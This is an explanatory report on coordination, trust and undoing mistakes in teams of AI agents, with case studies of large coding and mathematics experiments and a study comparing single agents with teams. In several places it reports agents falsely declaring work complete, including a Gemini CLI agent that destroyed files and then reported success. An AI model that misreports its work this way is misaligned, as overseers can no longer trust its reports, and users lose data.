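# Orchestration, trust and rollback in autonomous multi-agent systems

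## Agents that act together: the basic terms

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that divide up a task, act on files, databases and accounts, and pass results to one another with little human supervision. Orchestration means dividing the task and combining the results. Trust here concerns what each agent may do and whether the others can rely on its claims. Rollback means returning a system to an earlier state, or an equivalent one, after something has gone wrong.

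Even a small job can raise all of these problems. Suppose a travel company uses three agents. One books a flight and a hotel, one enters the cost in the company's ledger, and one emails the customer a confirmation. If the booking agent picks the wrong week, the ledger will show a charge for a trip nobody wanted and the customer will get the wrong dates, even though the other two agents followed their instructions correctly.

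### The agent loop

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing actions, carrying them out through tools and reading the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, which is a single action on the outside world such as a database write, an email or a payment. If the model requests a call, the program carries it out, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a message for the user without requesting another call.

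The model only produces text. The surrounding program, called the harness, carries out the actions, which makes it a natural place for safeguards. It can block a tool call, require a person's approval, or save a copy of a file before changing it. The model's only information about its surroundings is the text in its prompt, so if it misreads an error message, the mistake stays in the prompt and later steps build on it. When a long run approaches the prompt's maximum length, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version, which may omit a detail that seemed unimportant at the time.

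Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents from workflows, in which ordinary code fixes the order of the steps in advance. This difference affects recovery. If a programmer knows that a workflow will make a booking, record it and send an email, in that order, they can write an undo procedure for each step beforehand, but nobody knows which steps an agent will take until it has taken them.

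### Orchestrator and workers

In most teams, an orchestrator, which may be an agent or an ordinary program, divides the work among workers and collects their results. A team's topology is the pattern of who can send messages to whom. The travel agents form a chain. The team in Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* forms a hub, in which a lead agent creates several subagents that search in parallel and report back only to the lead. On Anthropic's own research tests, this team scored 90.2% higher than a single agent. However, multi-agent systems also used about 15 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as an ordinary chat, so some of the gain may come from using more computation.

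A handoff is the message or record with which one agent passes work or results to another. It can go wrong when it omits details the receiving agent needs. Anthropic found that each subagent needed an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. Early versions of the lead agent sent instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then looked into the 2021 shortage of car chips while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Similarly, if the travel company's booking agent reported "total 840" without a currency, the ledger agent would have to guess which currency to record.

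### Why long chains are fragile

Suppose each step of a task succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that *t* steps all succeed is *p*^*t*. At 99% per step, ten steps all succeed about 90% of the time and 100 steps about 37% of the time. If each of the three travel agents takes 30 steps, each has about a 74% chance of finishing its part without a mistake, but the chance that all three do is only about 40%.

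*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to find how many steps a task can have before the success rate drops to some level *s*, which is ln(*s*)/ln(*p*). For a 50% chance of success, 99% accuracy per step allows about 69 steps and 99.9% allows about 690, so a small gain in accuracy per step can make the feasible task ten times as long.

The arithmetic assumes that accuracy is constant and independent from step to step, and that no mistakes are corrected. The result depends heavily on the assumption about correction. If a check caught and repaired half of all errors, the effective accuracy would be 99.5% per step, and 100 steps would succeed about 61% of the time. Dependence between steps can make the success rate higher or lower than the formula predicts. Errors that share one cause, such as an outdated price list, tend to occur together,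 which leaves more runs free of errors than predicted.

Sinha and colleagues asked models to repeatedly look up a word's number in a supplied dictionary and add it to a running total. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first step, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy on the whole task within 15 turns. The researchers then inserted errors into the record of earlier turns, and the models made more new errors when the record contained more of them. Models that write out their reasoning before answering did not show this effect, and the best of those, GPT-5, completed more than 2,100 steps.

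This kind of dependence mostly worsens runs that have already gone wrong. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long agent tasks, describes an experiment that fits this pattern. Agents ran a simulated vending-machine business, and capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that derailed and rarely recovered. Chen and colleagues call independent compounding "a useful null model" and say that experiments have not confirmed it as a law. The 37% is likewise best treated as a baseline for comparison, since it is a poor forecast for any particular system.

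One way to reduce errors is to split a task into very small steps and have several agents vote on each, as in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). When one agent in a team hands work to another, the second may catch an error or accept it as fact. Error amplification measures how much more error a team produces than a single agent does.

### Tools borrowed from databases

Most of the vocabulary of rollback comes from banks and airlines, which had to cope with half-finished and conflicting updates long before agents existed. A transaction is a group of actions that should take effect together or not at all. In *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981), every transaction either commits, which makes its effects final and visible to others, or aborts, which leaves none of its effects in place. (A git commit, a saved change to code, is a different sense of the word.) The system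 writes an undo record to a log with each change, so that it can abort by working backwards through the log and reversing the transaction's changes.

This is ideal for the ledger agent, which can put its debit and credit in one transaction so that a crash between them never leaves one recorded without the other. But the flight booking is in the airline's system and the confirmation is in the customer's inbox. No single database controls the ledger, the booking and the confirmation, so nothing can abort the whole trip at once.

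Transactions that run at the same time can also interfere. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, constructs a case very close to the running example. A flight agent reads 14 June from a shared trip record and spends several seconds drafting its request, during which another agent changes the date to 21 June. The flight agent then books the wrong date, the 14th, even though no component has failed.

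A lock prevents this by making other processes wait to access a record until the holder has finished, often unnecessarily. In *On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control*, Kung and Robinson (1981) pointed out that if two processes each pick one of *n* records at random, they need a lock only about once in every *n* transactions. Their alternative, optimistic concurrency control, lets each transaction work on a private copy. Before writing back, the system checks whether another transaction has since changed the data. If one has, the transaction starts over.

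Both methods have greater drawbacks with agents, because an agent may spend minutes generating text between reading and writing. A lock makes everyone else wait that long, and a failed check means discarding the generated work. In Khan's tests, locking raised costs by a factor of up to 1.6 with one model and 2.3 with another, while an optimistic method added about 8% on one workload and had no clear effect on cost elsewhere. These results favour the optimistic method, but the check has to come before the travel company's request to the airline, because a later check could only detect the wrong ticket after the agent had bought it.

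A checkpoint is a saved state to which a system can later return. SE-ML's *Rollback & Reversibility*, a guide to software work with agents, gives the example of an agent that renames a function, updates the 12 places that use it, and then adjusts the tests and the documentation. Returning to the moment just after the renaming would leave those 12 places calling the function by a name that no longer exists. A useful checkpoint therefore marks a consistent state. A checkpoint also restores only what was saved. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's own state (its context and accumulated information) from the state of the world it has changed, and restoring the first does not change the second. For example, an agent that restarts from a checkpoint taken before it paid for a hotel may well pay again.

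Idempotence deals with that last problem. An idempotent action has the same effect whether an agent carries it out once or several times. For example, "set the balance to 400" is idempotent and "add 400" is not. This matters most when a request times out, because the caller cannot tell whether the request or only the reply was lost. Jena and Dalal (2024) describe the usual remedy in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, a draft internet standard. The caller attaches a unique key to the request, and a server that recognises the key returns the earlier result instead of, for example, charging a card twice. The caller must send the same request with the same key when it retries. A conventional program does so reliably, but an agent that rewrites its request after a restart might not.

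Compensation is a new action that offsets an earlier one, such as a refund for a charge. In Gray's example, an underpaid worker gets a second payment, and the first one stands. He took the principle from accountants, who correct errors by adding new entries and never alter existing ones. Database researchers later applied it to whole chains of transactions, known as sagas.

### What can be undone

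Agents' actions fall into three classes. A reversible action has an exact inverse, like ticking a box on a form that nobody has submitted. A compensable action has no exact inverse, but a later action can produce an acceptable state. For example, the travel company can cancel the hotel and lose a small fee. An irreversible action is one that no later action can undo. Sending an email is the standard example because the recipient can't unread it after reading it, as Vanlightly notes in *Remediation*.

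The boundaries between classes are less clear than the definitions suggest. *Task-State Governance* (2026) classifies a mistaken notification as compensable because a cancellation can be sent afterward. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) puts any intended delivery of content to outsiders in the most severe of its five classes. The disagreement is partly about what the message contains, since a correction can adequately fix a wrong departure time but can't undo the disclosure of another customer's passport number.

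Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever restores it must already have the authority to write it back, and no outside party may have seen the changed state or acted on it. The third requirement causes the most difficulty in a team, because how far one agent's action can be reversed depends on what the others do next. For example, a ledger agent's entry can be reversed exactly until an email agent sends the customer the total. Restoring an earlier state can also do damage. In tests where someone had edited a file after the agent, putting back the old copy erased that person's work.

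Waghmare and Sufi also sorted 536 tools that agents can call. They placed 333 in the lowest class, for read-only calls, 31 in the class for exact restoration, and 115 in the most severe class. These labels are drafts and still uncertain. When one of them reviewed 148 of the tools with AI assistance, 75 ratings matched the draft labels and 67 were more severe.

### Two meanings of trust

"Can this agent be trusted?" may mean "Does it have permission to do this?" or "Is what it says correct?" The two answers can easily differ. Vanlightly recounts how a user asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent proceeded as if it had worked. It tried to move the files one by one into the nonexistent folder, which destroyed them, then saw that the original folder was empty and declared that stage of the work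 complete. The agent had permission to move the files, but its report of success was false, and a second agent waiting for that report would have had no reason to doubt it.

The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts, here the travel company. Delegation passes a task, and some authority to carry it out, from a principal or agent to another agent. A credential is a key or token that proves identity or grants permission, such as the booking agent's key to the airline's system. Least privilege is the rule that each agent should hold only the permissions its task requires. For example, the email agent does not need a payment card, and the booking agent's card can have a limit. Delegation makes this rule harder to keep, because an agent that can hand out credentials can expand what the whole team can do. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) ranks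 twelve classes of agent actions by their consequences and how hard they are to undo, and places creating sub-agents and granting them credentials at the top, above moving money.

Standards for all this are at an early stage. In February 2026 the US standards institute NIST published a draft by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The draft asked industry and government how organisations should identify, authenticate and control agents, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. Better credentials would keep a stranger's agent out of the airline's system, but they would not stop the booking agent from booking the wrong week, because its credential allows it to book flights.

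Four questions apply to each of the ten cases that follow. Who or what coordinates the agents? What permissions and factual claims does each agent accept without checking? Which of its actions can somebody undo, and what does undoing them require? When one agent makes a mistake, how far does the error spread?

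## Hundreds of coding agents on one codebase

Software is a natural place to try large teams of agents because programmers already use version control to combine many people's work and recover old versions. The most widely used version control tool is git. A git repository holds a project's files and their history. Each commit saves a snapshot of the files, a branch is a line of commits, and a merge combines two branches. An agent can copy the repository, change its copy, and push the result to a shared one. If two agents have changed the same lines, git reports a merge conflict and somebody has to settle it.

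Git can't detect changes that merge cleanly but don't work together. Suppose one agent renames a function while another, in a different file, adds a call to it under the old name. Git merges both changes without a conflict, but the program no longer compiles.

### Five designs for building a browser

Cursor, which makes programming tools, tested how many agents could work on one project by having them build a web browser. Wilson Lin, the engineer behind the test, described the first results in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* in January 2026 and gave a fuller account the next month in *Towards self-driving codebases*. He began with a single agent and repeatedly told it to keep going. It wrote good code in small pieces but lost track of the project as a whole and often reported success when it was far from finished. He then started several agents by hand on separate parts of the browser.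 This was faster, but the results were not much better because the agents couldn't communicate.

The first real team had no leader, and every agent read a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated the file. A lock was supposed to stop two agents from claiming the same task, but agents held it for too long, failed to release it, tried to take it when they already had it, or changed the file without it. More detailed prompts did not help. Even when the locking worked, 20 agents produced only as much as one to three would, because they spent most of their time waiting.

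Cursor next replaced the lock with optimistic concurrency control, so a write failed only if the file had changed since the agent read it. This was simpler and cut the waiting, but still no agent was responsible for the browser as a whole. Agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and the project went for long periods without progress.

The third design therefore gave agents different roles. A planner wrote out the approach and what the team had to deliver. An executor was responsible for completing that plan and could hand tasks to workers. When the executor finished, a judge decided whether to run another round. Workers could concentrate on narrow tasks because other agents were responsible for the whole project, and many of the coordination problems went away. But each round took as long as its slowest worker. The plan was also fixed at the start of each round, so agents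 heading in a bad direction couldn't change course until the next one.

To remove the rounds, Cursor merged the planner into the executor, which now ran continuously, could change its plan at any time and did not wait for all its workers. Cursor also dropped the judge, as agents seemed reasonably good at following instructions to the end. The executor then began to sleep at random, write code itself, create only a few narrow tasks, fail to merge its workers' changes properly and prematurely claim to be finished. Lin concluded that it had too many jobs. He listed nine, including researching, planning, reviewing code and deciding when the work was done.

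The final design splits those jobs up again without bringing back the rounds. A root planner is responsible for the user's whole request. It studies the code and issues tasks, but writes no code. When part of the work is big enough, a planner creates a subplanner responsible for only that part, which can create subplanners of its own. Each worker takes one task, works on its own copy of the repository and communicates with nobody until it is done. It then writes a single handoff, which the harness delivers to the planner that requested the task.

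The handoff covers what the worker did, its concerns and findings, and any departures from the task. The planner also fetches the latest code, so it can notice when a plan is out of date and issue new tasks. Information from the workers passes up the tree to planners with a wider view, so no agent has to follow what hundreds of others are doing. However, the planner relies on the handoff being accurate. It can inspect the code, but the final design has no agent assigned to compare each handoff with the work.

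In an interview with the programmer Simon Willison, Lin said that about 2,000 agents ran at the peak, roughly 300 to a machine. Each machine had its own part of the project. *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026) includes a screenshot of one team working on CSS, the language that controls how web pages look. After 46 hours, the team had nine planners, 111 tasks under way and 232 finished. Once a team had started, people could only stop it, not redirect it.

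Over one week, the system made 10 million tool calls and peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour. That peak was probably brief, because the project had nearly 30,000 commits by late January, an average of fewer than 180 an hour even if they were all made in one week.

### Letting errors through

Cursor at first required every commit to be completely correct, so a mistake as small as a typo would stop all commits. Workers would leave their own tasks to fix it, and many agents would work on the same fix at once and overwrite one another's changes. Cursor then began to allow commits with small errors, expecting other agents to fix them soon. According to Lin, the errors did not pile up, and their rate stayed low and steady.

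The average number of errors in the code at any moment equals the rate of new errors multiplied by how long each one lasts on average. As a rough example, suppose agents make 1,000 commits an hour, 2% of them break something, and each breakage lasts 15 minutes. That gives 20 new errors an hour and an average of five in the code at a time. The average stays steady as long as fixes keep pace with new errors. But if the errors arise independently, the code is completely free of them less than 1% of the time, so a program with a low, stable error rate can still fail to compile almost all the time.

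Lin proposes a separate "green" branch, named after the colour that marks passing tests. An agent would regularly take a snapshot of the shared code, fix whatever was broken, and release that version. Only a few chosen commits would then have to be correct, instead of every one. Lin says such a system needs this branch, but gives no results from using one.

Cursor also removed the integrator for speed. This agent checked the quality of all work and resolved conflicts before anything reached the shared code, and Cursor found it was holding up hundreds of workers. At 1,000 commits an hour, one integrator would have 3.6 seconds for each. Cursor had the workers merge their own changes instead. Lin told Willison that most commits caused no merge conflict, because the planners had divided the work well. That is good evidence that the planners did their job, but it doesn't rule out clashes that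 git can't detect, like the renamed function.

Agents did not fix every mistake within a few commits. Mistakes in the original instructions reached every agent and produced no error message. Agents told to implement the web's technical standards spent their time on features that few sites use. The first simple version of the browser had a structure that could not be extended into a full browser. The instructions asked for a browser built from scratch but didn't say which existing libraries were off limits, so agents used several. One agent added QuickJS, an existing JavaScript engine, rather than wait for the one other agents were still writing.

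People had to correct these mistakes by rewriting the instructions and starting again. In a later run, Lin listed the forbidden libraries and had the agents break the code into many self-contained packages. Splitting up the code left the repository badly broken at first, but the agents got it back towards working code within a few days. They also spent much less time waiting for the code to compile, which raised output several times over.

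### What outsiders found in the code

Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, announced that the browser "kind of works" in a post that Goldman (2026) reports drew over 6 million views. Two days after Lin's first article, a programmer who writes as embedding-shapes tried to build the browser and got 34 errors. In *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, embedding-shapes (2026) also found that the project's automatic tests were failing and that none of the roughly 100 past commits checked compiled cleanly. embedding-shapes guesses that the agents never ran the compiler, but that seems unlikely, since the log in Willison's screenshot from a week later shows them running it along with various tests. A team that tolerates a small, steady number of errors would produce a similar commit history.

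Cursor then added build instructions. Three days after that criticism, Willison followed them and got a working window, as he reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026). Google's home page and his own site were legible and looked mostly right, with obvious faults such as a huge plus sign floating near a button. It is unclear whether agents or people made the repairs between the criticism and his build. If people did, that would weaken Cursor's claim that the system needed no intervention.

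A program can run and still be hard to change. Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) gave the code 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, among the worst 5% of the systems the firm sees, and 2.1 out of 5 for architecture. The low architecture score means the parts depend heavily on one another, so a change in one is more likely to break something elsewhere. The firm estimates that changes would take about four times as long as in a well-built system. It sells this kind of analysis, so it has a reason to find problems, but it applied the same scoring model it uses on tens of thousands of other systems. The low scores are roughly what one would expect after removing the only agent that checked quality across the whole project.

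*One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) describes how the critic, embedding-shapes, built a rival browser by directing a single agent for three days. Both browsers are written in Rust. The rival has 20,000 lines, while Cursor's had well over a million, and it displays pages without any outside Rust libraries, though it uses the operating system's own tools for text and images. The comparison suggests that lines of code and commits per hour are poor measures of what a team has achieved. It doesn't show that one agent beats 2,000, because the smaller project attempted far less and had a person steering it throughout. The next section covers experiments that compare single agents with teams on equal terms.

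### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

Anthropic's experiment of February 2026 used far fewer agents and no leader. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. Each agent ran in its own container, an isolated environment on a computer, and worked through sessions in an endless loop. The agents could communicate only through the shared repository.

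An agent claimed a task by adding a small text file, such as "parse_if_statement.txt", to a folder and pushing it to the shared repository. Git rejects a push if someone else has pushed since the agent last fetched the files. So if two agents went for the same task, the second had to fetch the latest files, saw the first agent's claim and picked another task. When an agent finished, it merged in the others' changes, pushed its own and deleted the claim.

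A likely reason Carlini's locks worked is that each covered a single task, so a forgotten lock would block only that task while the rest of the team carried on. At Cursor, every agent needed the same file, and one agent that forgot to release the lock held up everybody. Team size doesn't explain the difference, because Cursor's locks had failed with 20 agents. Git also enforced Carlini's locks, so the agents hardly needed to understand locking. In practice, the scheme was closer to optimistic concurrency control. An agent tried to claim a task and chose another if that failed, losing only a short text file.

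That can't be the full explanation, because Cursor also tried an optimistic method and its agents still avoided hard problems. Carlini's agents usually took whatever problem seemed most obvious next, and this was good enough for building a C compiler. C compilers have large existing test suites, and every failing test was a separate task with a clear finish. The tests therefore provided much of the task breakdown that Cursor needed planners to produce. This comparison is only suggestive, since the two teams used different models and neither tried the other's system.

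The lock files stopped helping when the agents began compiling the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Compiling it is one huge task, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's fixes.

Carlini solved this with GCC, an established C compiler that already compiles the kernel correctly. A new test compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest, selected at random, with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault was not in the selected files. If it broke, the agent switched some of them back to GCC and tried again, which narrowed the search.

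To see why this let the agents work in parallel, suppose the kernel had 1,000 files and the new compiler got 20 of them wrong. If every agent compiled the whole kernel with it, they would all hit the same first failure. A random batch of 50 files contains one bad file on average, and different agents' batches will usually contain different ones. An agent can then find a single bad file in about six builds by repeatedly halving its batch. This method misses faults that appear only when two particular files are both compiled with the new compiler, and Carlini needed another round of tests to find those pairs.

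The comparison also meant that agents didn't have to rely on each other's claims, since GCC supplied a known correct result. Carlini says that most of his effort went into tests and similar feedback, because agents will solve the wrong problem if the test is wrong. Towards the end, new features kept breaking old ones, so he added automatic checks to stop new commits from breaking existing code. Cursor had instead loosened its checks. The difference in pace probably explains much of this. Carlini's team ran nearly 2,000 sessions in two weeks, or about six an hour, and checks that would cause a backlog at 1,000 commits an hour can keep up with that.

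The sessions cost just under $20,000 and produced 100,000 lines of code. The compiler can build a working Linux kernel for three types of processor and passes 99% of most compiler test suites. It relies on GCC for one early stage of starting Linux on x86 processors, and the programs it compiles run more slowly than those GCC compiles with all optimisation turned off. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, creator of the widely used compiler system LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. However, the agents' new features and repairs still frequently broke things that had worked. The checks could catch this damage but did not make the agents better at avoiding it, and Carlini could not fix several of the remaining faults because of it.

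### Ten thousand agents on one proof

In September 2026, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the best-known in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. The agents proved that it can, for a fluid that starts at rest and has a smooth force acting on it.

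OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the company divided its agents into groups of different sizes, and that agents could communicate within their own group. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once. OpenAI gave some groups the versions of the problem that require proving flows stay smooth and others the versions that require proving they break down, so it did not have to guess the answer in advance.

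People coordinated the groups. After about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents had settled a related question about fluids without viscosity, the internal friction that smooths out motion. OpenAI's researchers took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents to it from other problems and gave them the new result. They also switched the agents to a newer version of the model partway through. Later they used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and put them into new prompts for the others. The group that succeeded had received this kind of guidance.

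OpenAI does not describe how the 10,000 agents divided the work among themselves, so it isn't known whether they formed anything like Cursor's tree of planners. The agents reached the proof about 88 hours after the first one started. Their work on Navier–Stokes involved 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens of output, or about 48,000 tokens per message. This suggests that they did most of their thinking alone and wrote to one another fairly rarely.

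Checking took another 17 hours. GPT-6 Astra, another of OpenAI's models, rewrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every logical step. The result of that check doesn't depend on how the agents found the proof or on whether their messages were true. A false claim from one agent could have wasted much of the others' time, but a proof that relied on it would not have passed. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that people still have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one they meant to prove.

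Lean also can't show where an idea came from. Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, had just solved closely related problems, partly with OpenAI's models. Quanta Magazine reports that Buckmaster appeared to suggest OpenAI had benefited from their work. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw that work before its release, but says it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

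No tool can check a browser the way Lean checks a proof. A compiler catches a misspelled function name, but it can't check whether a page looks right or whether the structure of the code will last. Mathematical work also leaves very little to undo. OpenAI's agents were monitored and isolated while they ran code and read a stored copy of the internet, and they could simply drop an approach that failed.

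### The coordinator as a product

The pattern of one coordinator and many isolated workers is now available as a commercial product. *Orchestration Is the Easy Part of an Agent Fleet* (Churchill, 2026) reports that Anthropic launched Claude Code Projects in beta on 17 September 2026. The user talks to a coordinator in one long conversation, and the coordinator turns requests into tasks and starts a worker, or "thread", for each. The threads normally run in the cloud, so they continue after the user closes the laptop.

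According to Anthropic's product documentation, *Claude がプロジェクトで進行中の作業を調整する*, each cloud thread works on its own branch and, where needed, opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge that branch. The coordinator sees what the threads report but not every step they take. Like Cursor's handoffs, this reduces how much the coordinator has to read but leaves it vulnerable to wrong reports. A person can use the pull request to review the code itself before it is merged.

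Cloud threads read the file of written guidance in each repository, but they don't load the permission rules or hooks stored there. Hooks are scripts that run automatically at set points in an agent's work. A hook that a company uses to block dangerous commands, for example, won't run in these threads. Threads may also have access to the outside services that the user has connected to their account.

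All new threads start with the project's instructions, and cloud threads also share its memory. This saves the user from repeating things, but a mistake in either one reaches every thread that uses it. Churchill, who has run a similar system by hand for months, warns that shared memory keeps old decisions without showing that they have since changed. If ten threads read the same outdated fact, they will all make the same mistake. Separate branches don't prevent this, because the mistake comes from the shared information and not from threads interfering with one another.

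Cursor has its own product, also called Projects. Robbins and Lindh's *Introducing Projects* describes it as a coordinator that writes no code and can direct thousands of agents. They say that people who mainly use Projects merge six times as many pull requests. That figure comes from Cursor, which sells the product, and the heaviest users may well have been the most productive programmers already. Robbins and Lindh also describe reviewing each change closely at first and less closely as the fixes hold up. This is sensible for many small, similar changes, but as people review less, they become less likely to notice an unusual one.

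### What version control can undo

Git makes changes to files easy to reverse, especially before a merge. A worker's branch is a private copy, so if the work is bad, the team can delete the branch without anyone else having to do anything. Merging is like committing a database transaction, because other agents then start to build on the change.

A team can undo a merged change in two ways. It can return the whole branch to an earlier snapshot, which restores the files exactly but discards all later changes. Or it can revert the one change by adding a commit that applies the opposite edit, which leaves the history intact. Reverting gets harder as other work accumulates on top. At Cursor's peak rate, a mistake that went unnoticed for six hours could have 6,000 later commits above it, some of which might depend on it. Repairing the current version is often easier, and Cursor's agents generally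 did that.

Rolling back also requires an earlier snapshot that works. Git had saved all of the 100 or so commits that embedding-shapes went through, but none of them compiled cleanly. The history held hardly any useful checkpoints, which is a further argument for Lin's green branch, where each version would be one that somebody had already fixed.

Git restores only what an agent has committed. If an agent edits a file and then runs "git restore", a command that puts back the saved version, it loses the uncommitted edits. Lin noticed so many agents running this command at once that they delayed one another. Git also can't restore running programs. One of Carlini's agents accidentally killed every process of a certain type, including the loop that kept the agent itself running. Going back to an earlier commit could not restart the loop, although the container would have kept the damage from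 spreading to the rest of the machine.

The same limit applies to whatever the code does once it is in use. At many companies, merging a change automatically releases it to customers. If the new version writes wrong prices into a database or sends out emails, reverting the commit restores the old code but doesn't correct the prices or recall the emails. For actions like these, a team needs either compensation or a way to delay them until they are safe, and git provides neither.

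## A controlled comparison of one agent with teams

None of the coding teams in the last section had a single-agent counterpart with the same model, tools and budget, so it is hard to tell how much the teamwork contributed. Researchers at Google and MIT ran this kind of comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), giving single agents and four kinds of team the same tests. They released the study in December 2025 and later enlarged it.

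The enlarged study covers 260 configurations, each combining a model, a team structure and a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). It tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four of the benchmarks in all five structures, for 180 configurations. It tested eight models on the other two benchmarks, because Anthropic had withdrawn Claude Sonnet 3.7 by then. Prompts and tools stayed the same across structures, so the main difference was which agents could communicate with each other.

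### Five topologies

The simplest structure is a single agent, which can run its loop up to ten times. In an independent team, three agents work in parallel without contact, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them or taking a vote. In a centralised team, an orchestrator hands out subtasks for up to five rounds to three workers, who report only to it. Anthropic's research system also has a central orchestrator. In a decentralised team, three agents all exchange messages over three rounds of debate and try to reach a consensus. A hybrid team has an orchestrator but also lets the workers send one another a limited number of messages.

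Teams need more turns, or rounds of reasoning and response, than a single agent. Kim and colleagues define a team's overhead as the percentage of extra turns it takes. Independent teams exchange no messages, but they still have some overhead because three agents are working.

| Structure | Average turns | Overhead | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 7.2 | – | 46.6% |
| Independent | 11.4 | 58% | 37.0% |
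| Decentralised | 26.1 | 263% | 47.7% |
| Centralised | 27.7 | 285% | 46.3% |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 515% | 45.2% |

Every structure had about the same budget of reasoning tokens, averaging 4,800 per attempt. Structures that took more turns therefore had fewer tokens for each turn, roughly 670 for a single agent and 110 for a hybrid team. This is very tight, since OpenAI's agents produced ten times as much text per message while working on the Navier–Stokes problem. Coordination might burden teams less if they had a larger token budget.

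Compute was also less closely matched than "the same compute" suggests. A single agent had ten iterations, while the three workers in a centralised team could use up to 45 between them. Centralised teams had nearly the same success rate as single agents but about a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens, which implies that they used about three times as many tokens. Some of the teams' gains may therefore come from extra computation. Their losses are more convincing because they occurred despite the extra computation.

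### Results by task

The percentages for teams in the next table are changes relative to the single agent's success rate. On financial analysis, for example, success rose from 34.9% to 63.1%, a gain of 28 percentage points and a relative increase of 80.8%.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | Centralised, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
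| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | Decentralised, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | Decentralised, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | Independent, +1.7% | Centralised, −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

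Across all the benchmarks and team structures, the average change was −0.3%. Teams did make a difference, but large gains on one benchmark offset large losses on another. No structure was best on every benchmark. Independent teams did worse than the other teams on five benchmarks and better on the sixth.

### Crafting a wall and analysing a company

Kim and colleagues compared records of individual runs to see why the same teams did so well at finance and so badly at planning. One PlanCraft task is to make a diorite wall, which needs six blocks of diorite in a two-by-three arrangement. A single agent took three turns to look up the recipe, move the blocks onto the crafting grid and craft the wall.

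A centralised team split the job among three agents. One researched the recipe, another checked which materials were available, and the third did the crafting. Only the crafting was necessary, because looking up a recipe is instant and every agent could already see the materials. The other two assignments produced messages, and writing and reading them used up part of the team's limited budget.

In *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, Banu (2026) illustrates this overhead with a three-step bug fix. At 100 tokens a step, one agent uses 300 tokens. Three agents use 390, because they need two handoffs, each taking 25 tokens for the message and 20 for working out the missing context. The handoffs can't add any information about the earlier steps, and they may lose some. The extra 30% is only worthwhile if one of the agents has knowledge or abilities that the others lack.

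On the finance tasks, a centralised team did better than a single agent. The single agent searched for news of a merger, looked briefly at regulatory filings, then spent several more turns following leads one at a time and still covered too little. The team gave regulation and news to one worker, company filings to another and the effect on operations to a third. The workers did not have to wait for one another, and the orchestrator combined their findings. The larger allowance of iterations may explain part of this gain, but it can't explain all of it, because the same allowance did not help at crafting.

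The travel company from the first section does both kinds of work. Comparing prices at 30 hotels is easy to divide among agents. Booking a trip, recording its cost and confirming it to the customer must happen in order, so extra agents mostly add handoffs.

### The 45% threshold

The study's main general finding is that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. This is because an agent that often succeeds alone leaves less room for improvement, while coordinating a team still adds overhead.

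The figure comes from a regression, a formula fitted to the results to predict success from features of the model, the task and the team. In this formula, the benefit of adding agents is proportional to 0.040 − 0.236*b*, where *b* is the single agent's success rate in standard deviations above the average. The benefit is zero when *b* is 0.040/0.236, or about 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of roughly 45%.

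The threshold is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so even if the other coefficient were exactly right, the threshold could lie anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it. The other coefficient is also doubtful, because it is statistically significant in the basic analysis (*p* = 0.004) but not after correcting for similarity among results from the same benchmark (*p* = 0.105).

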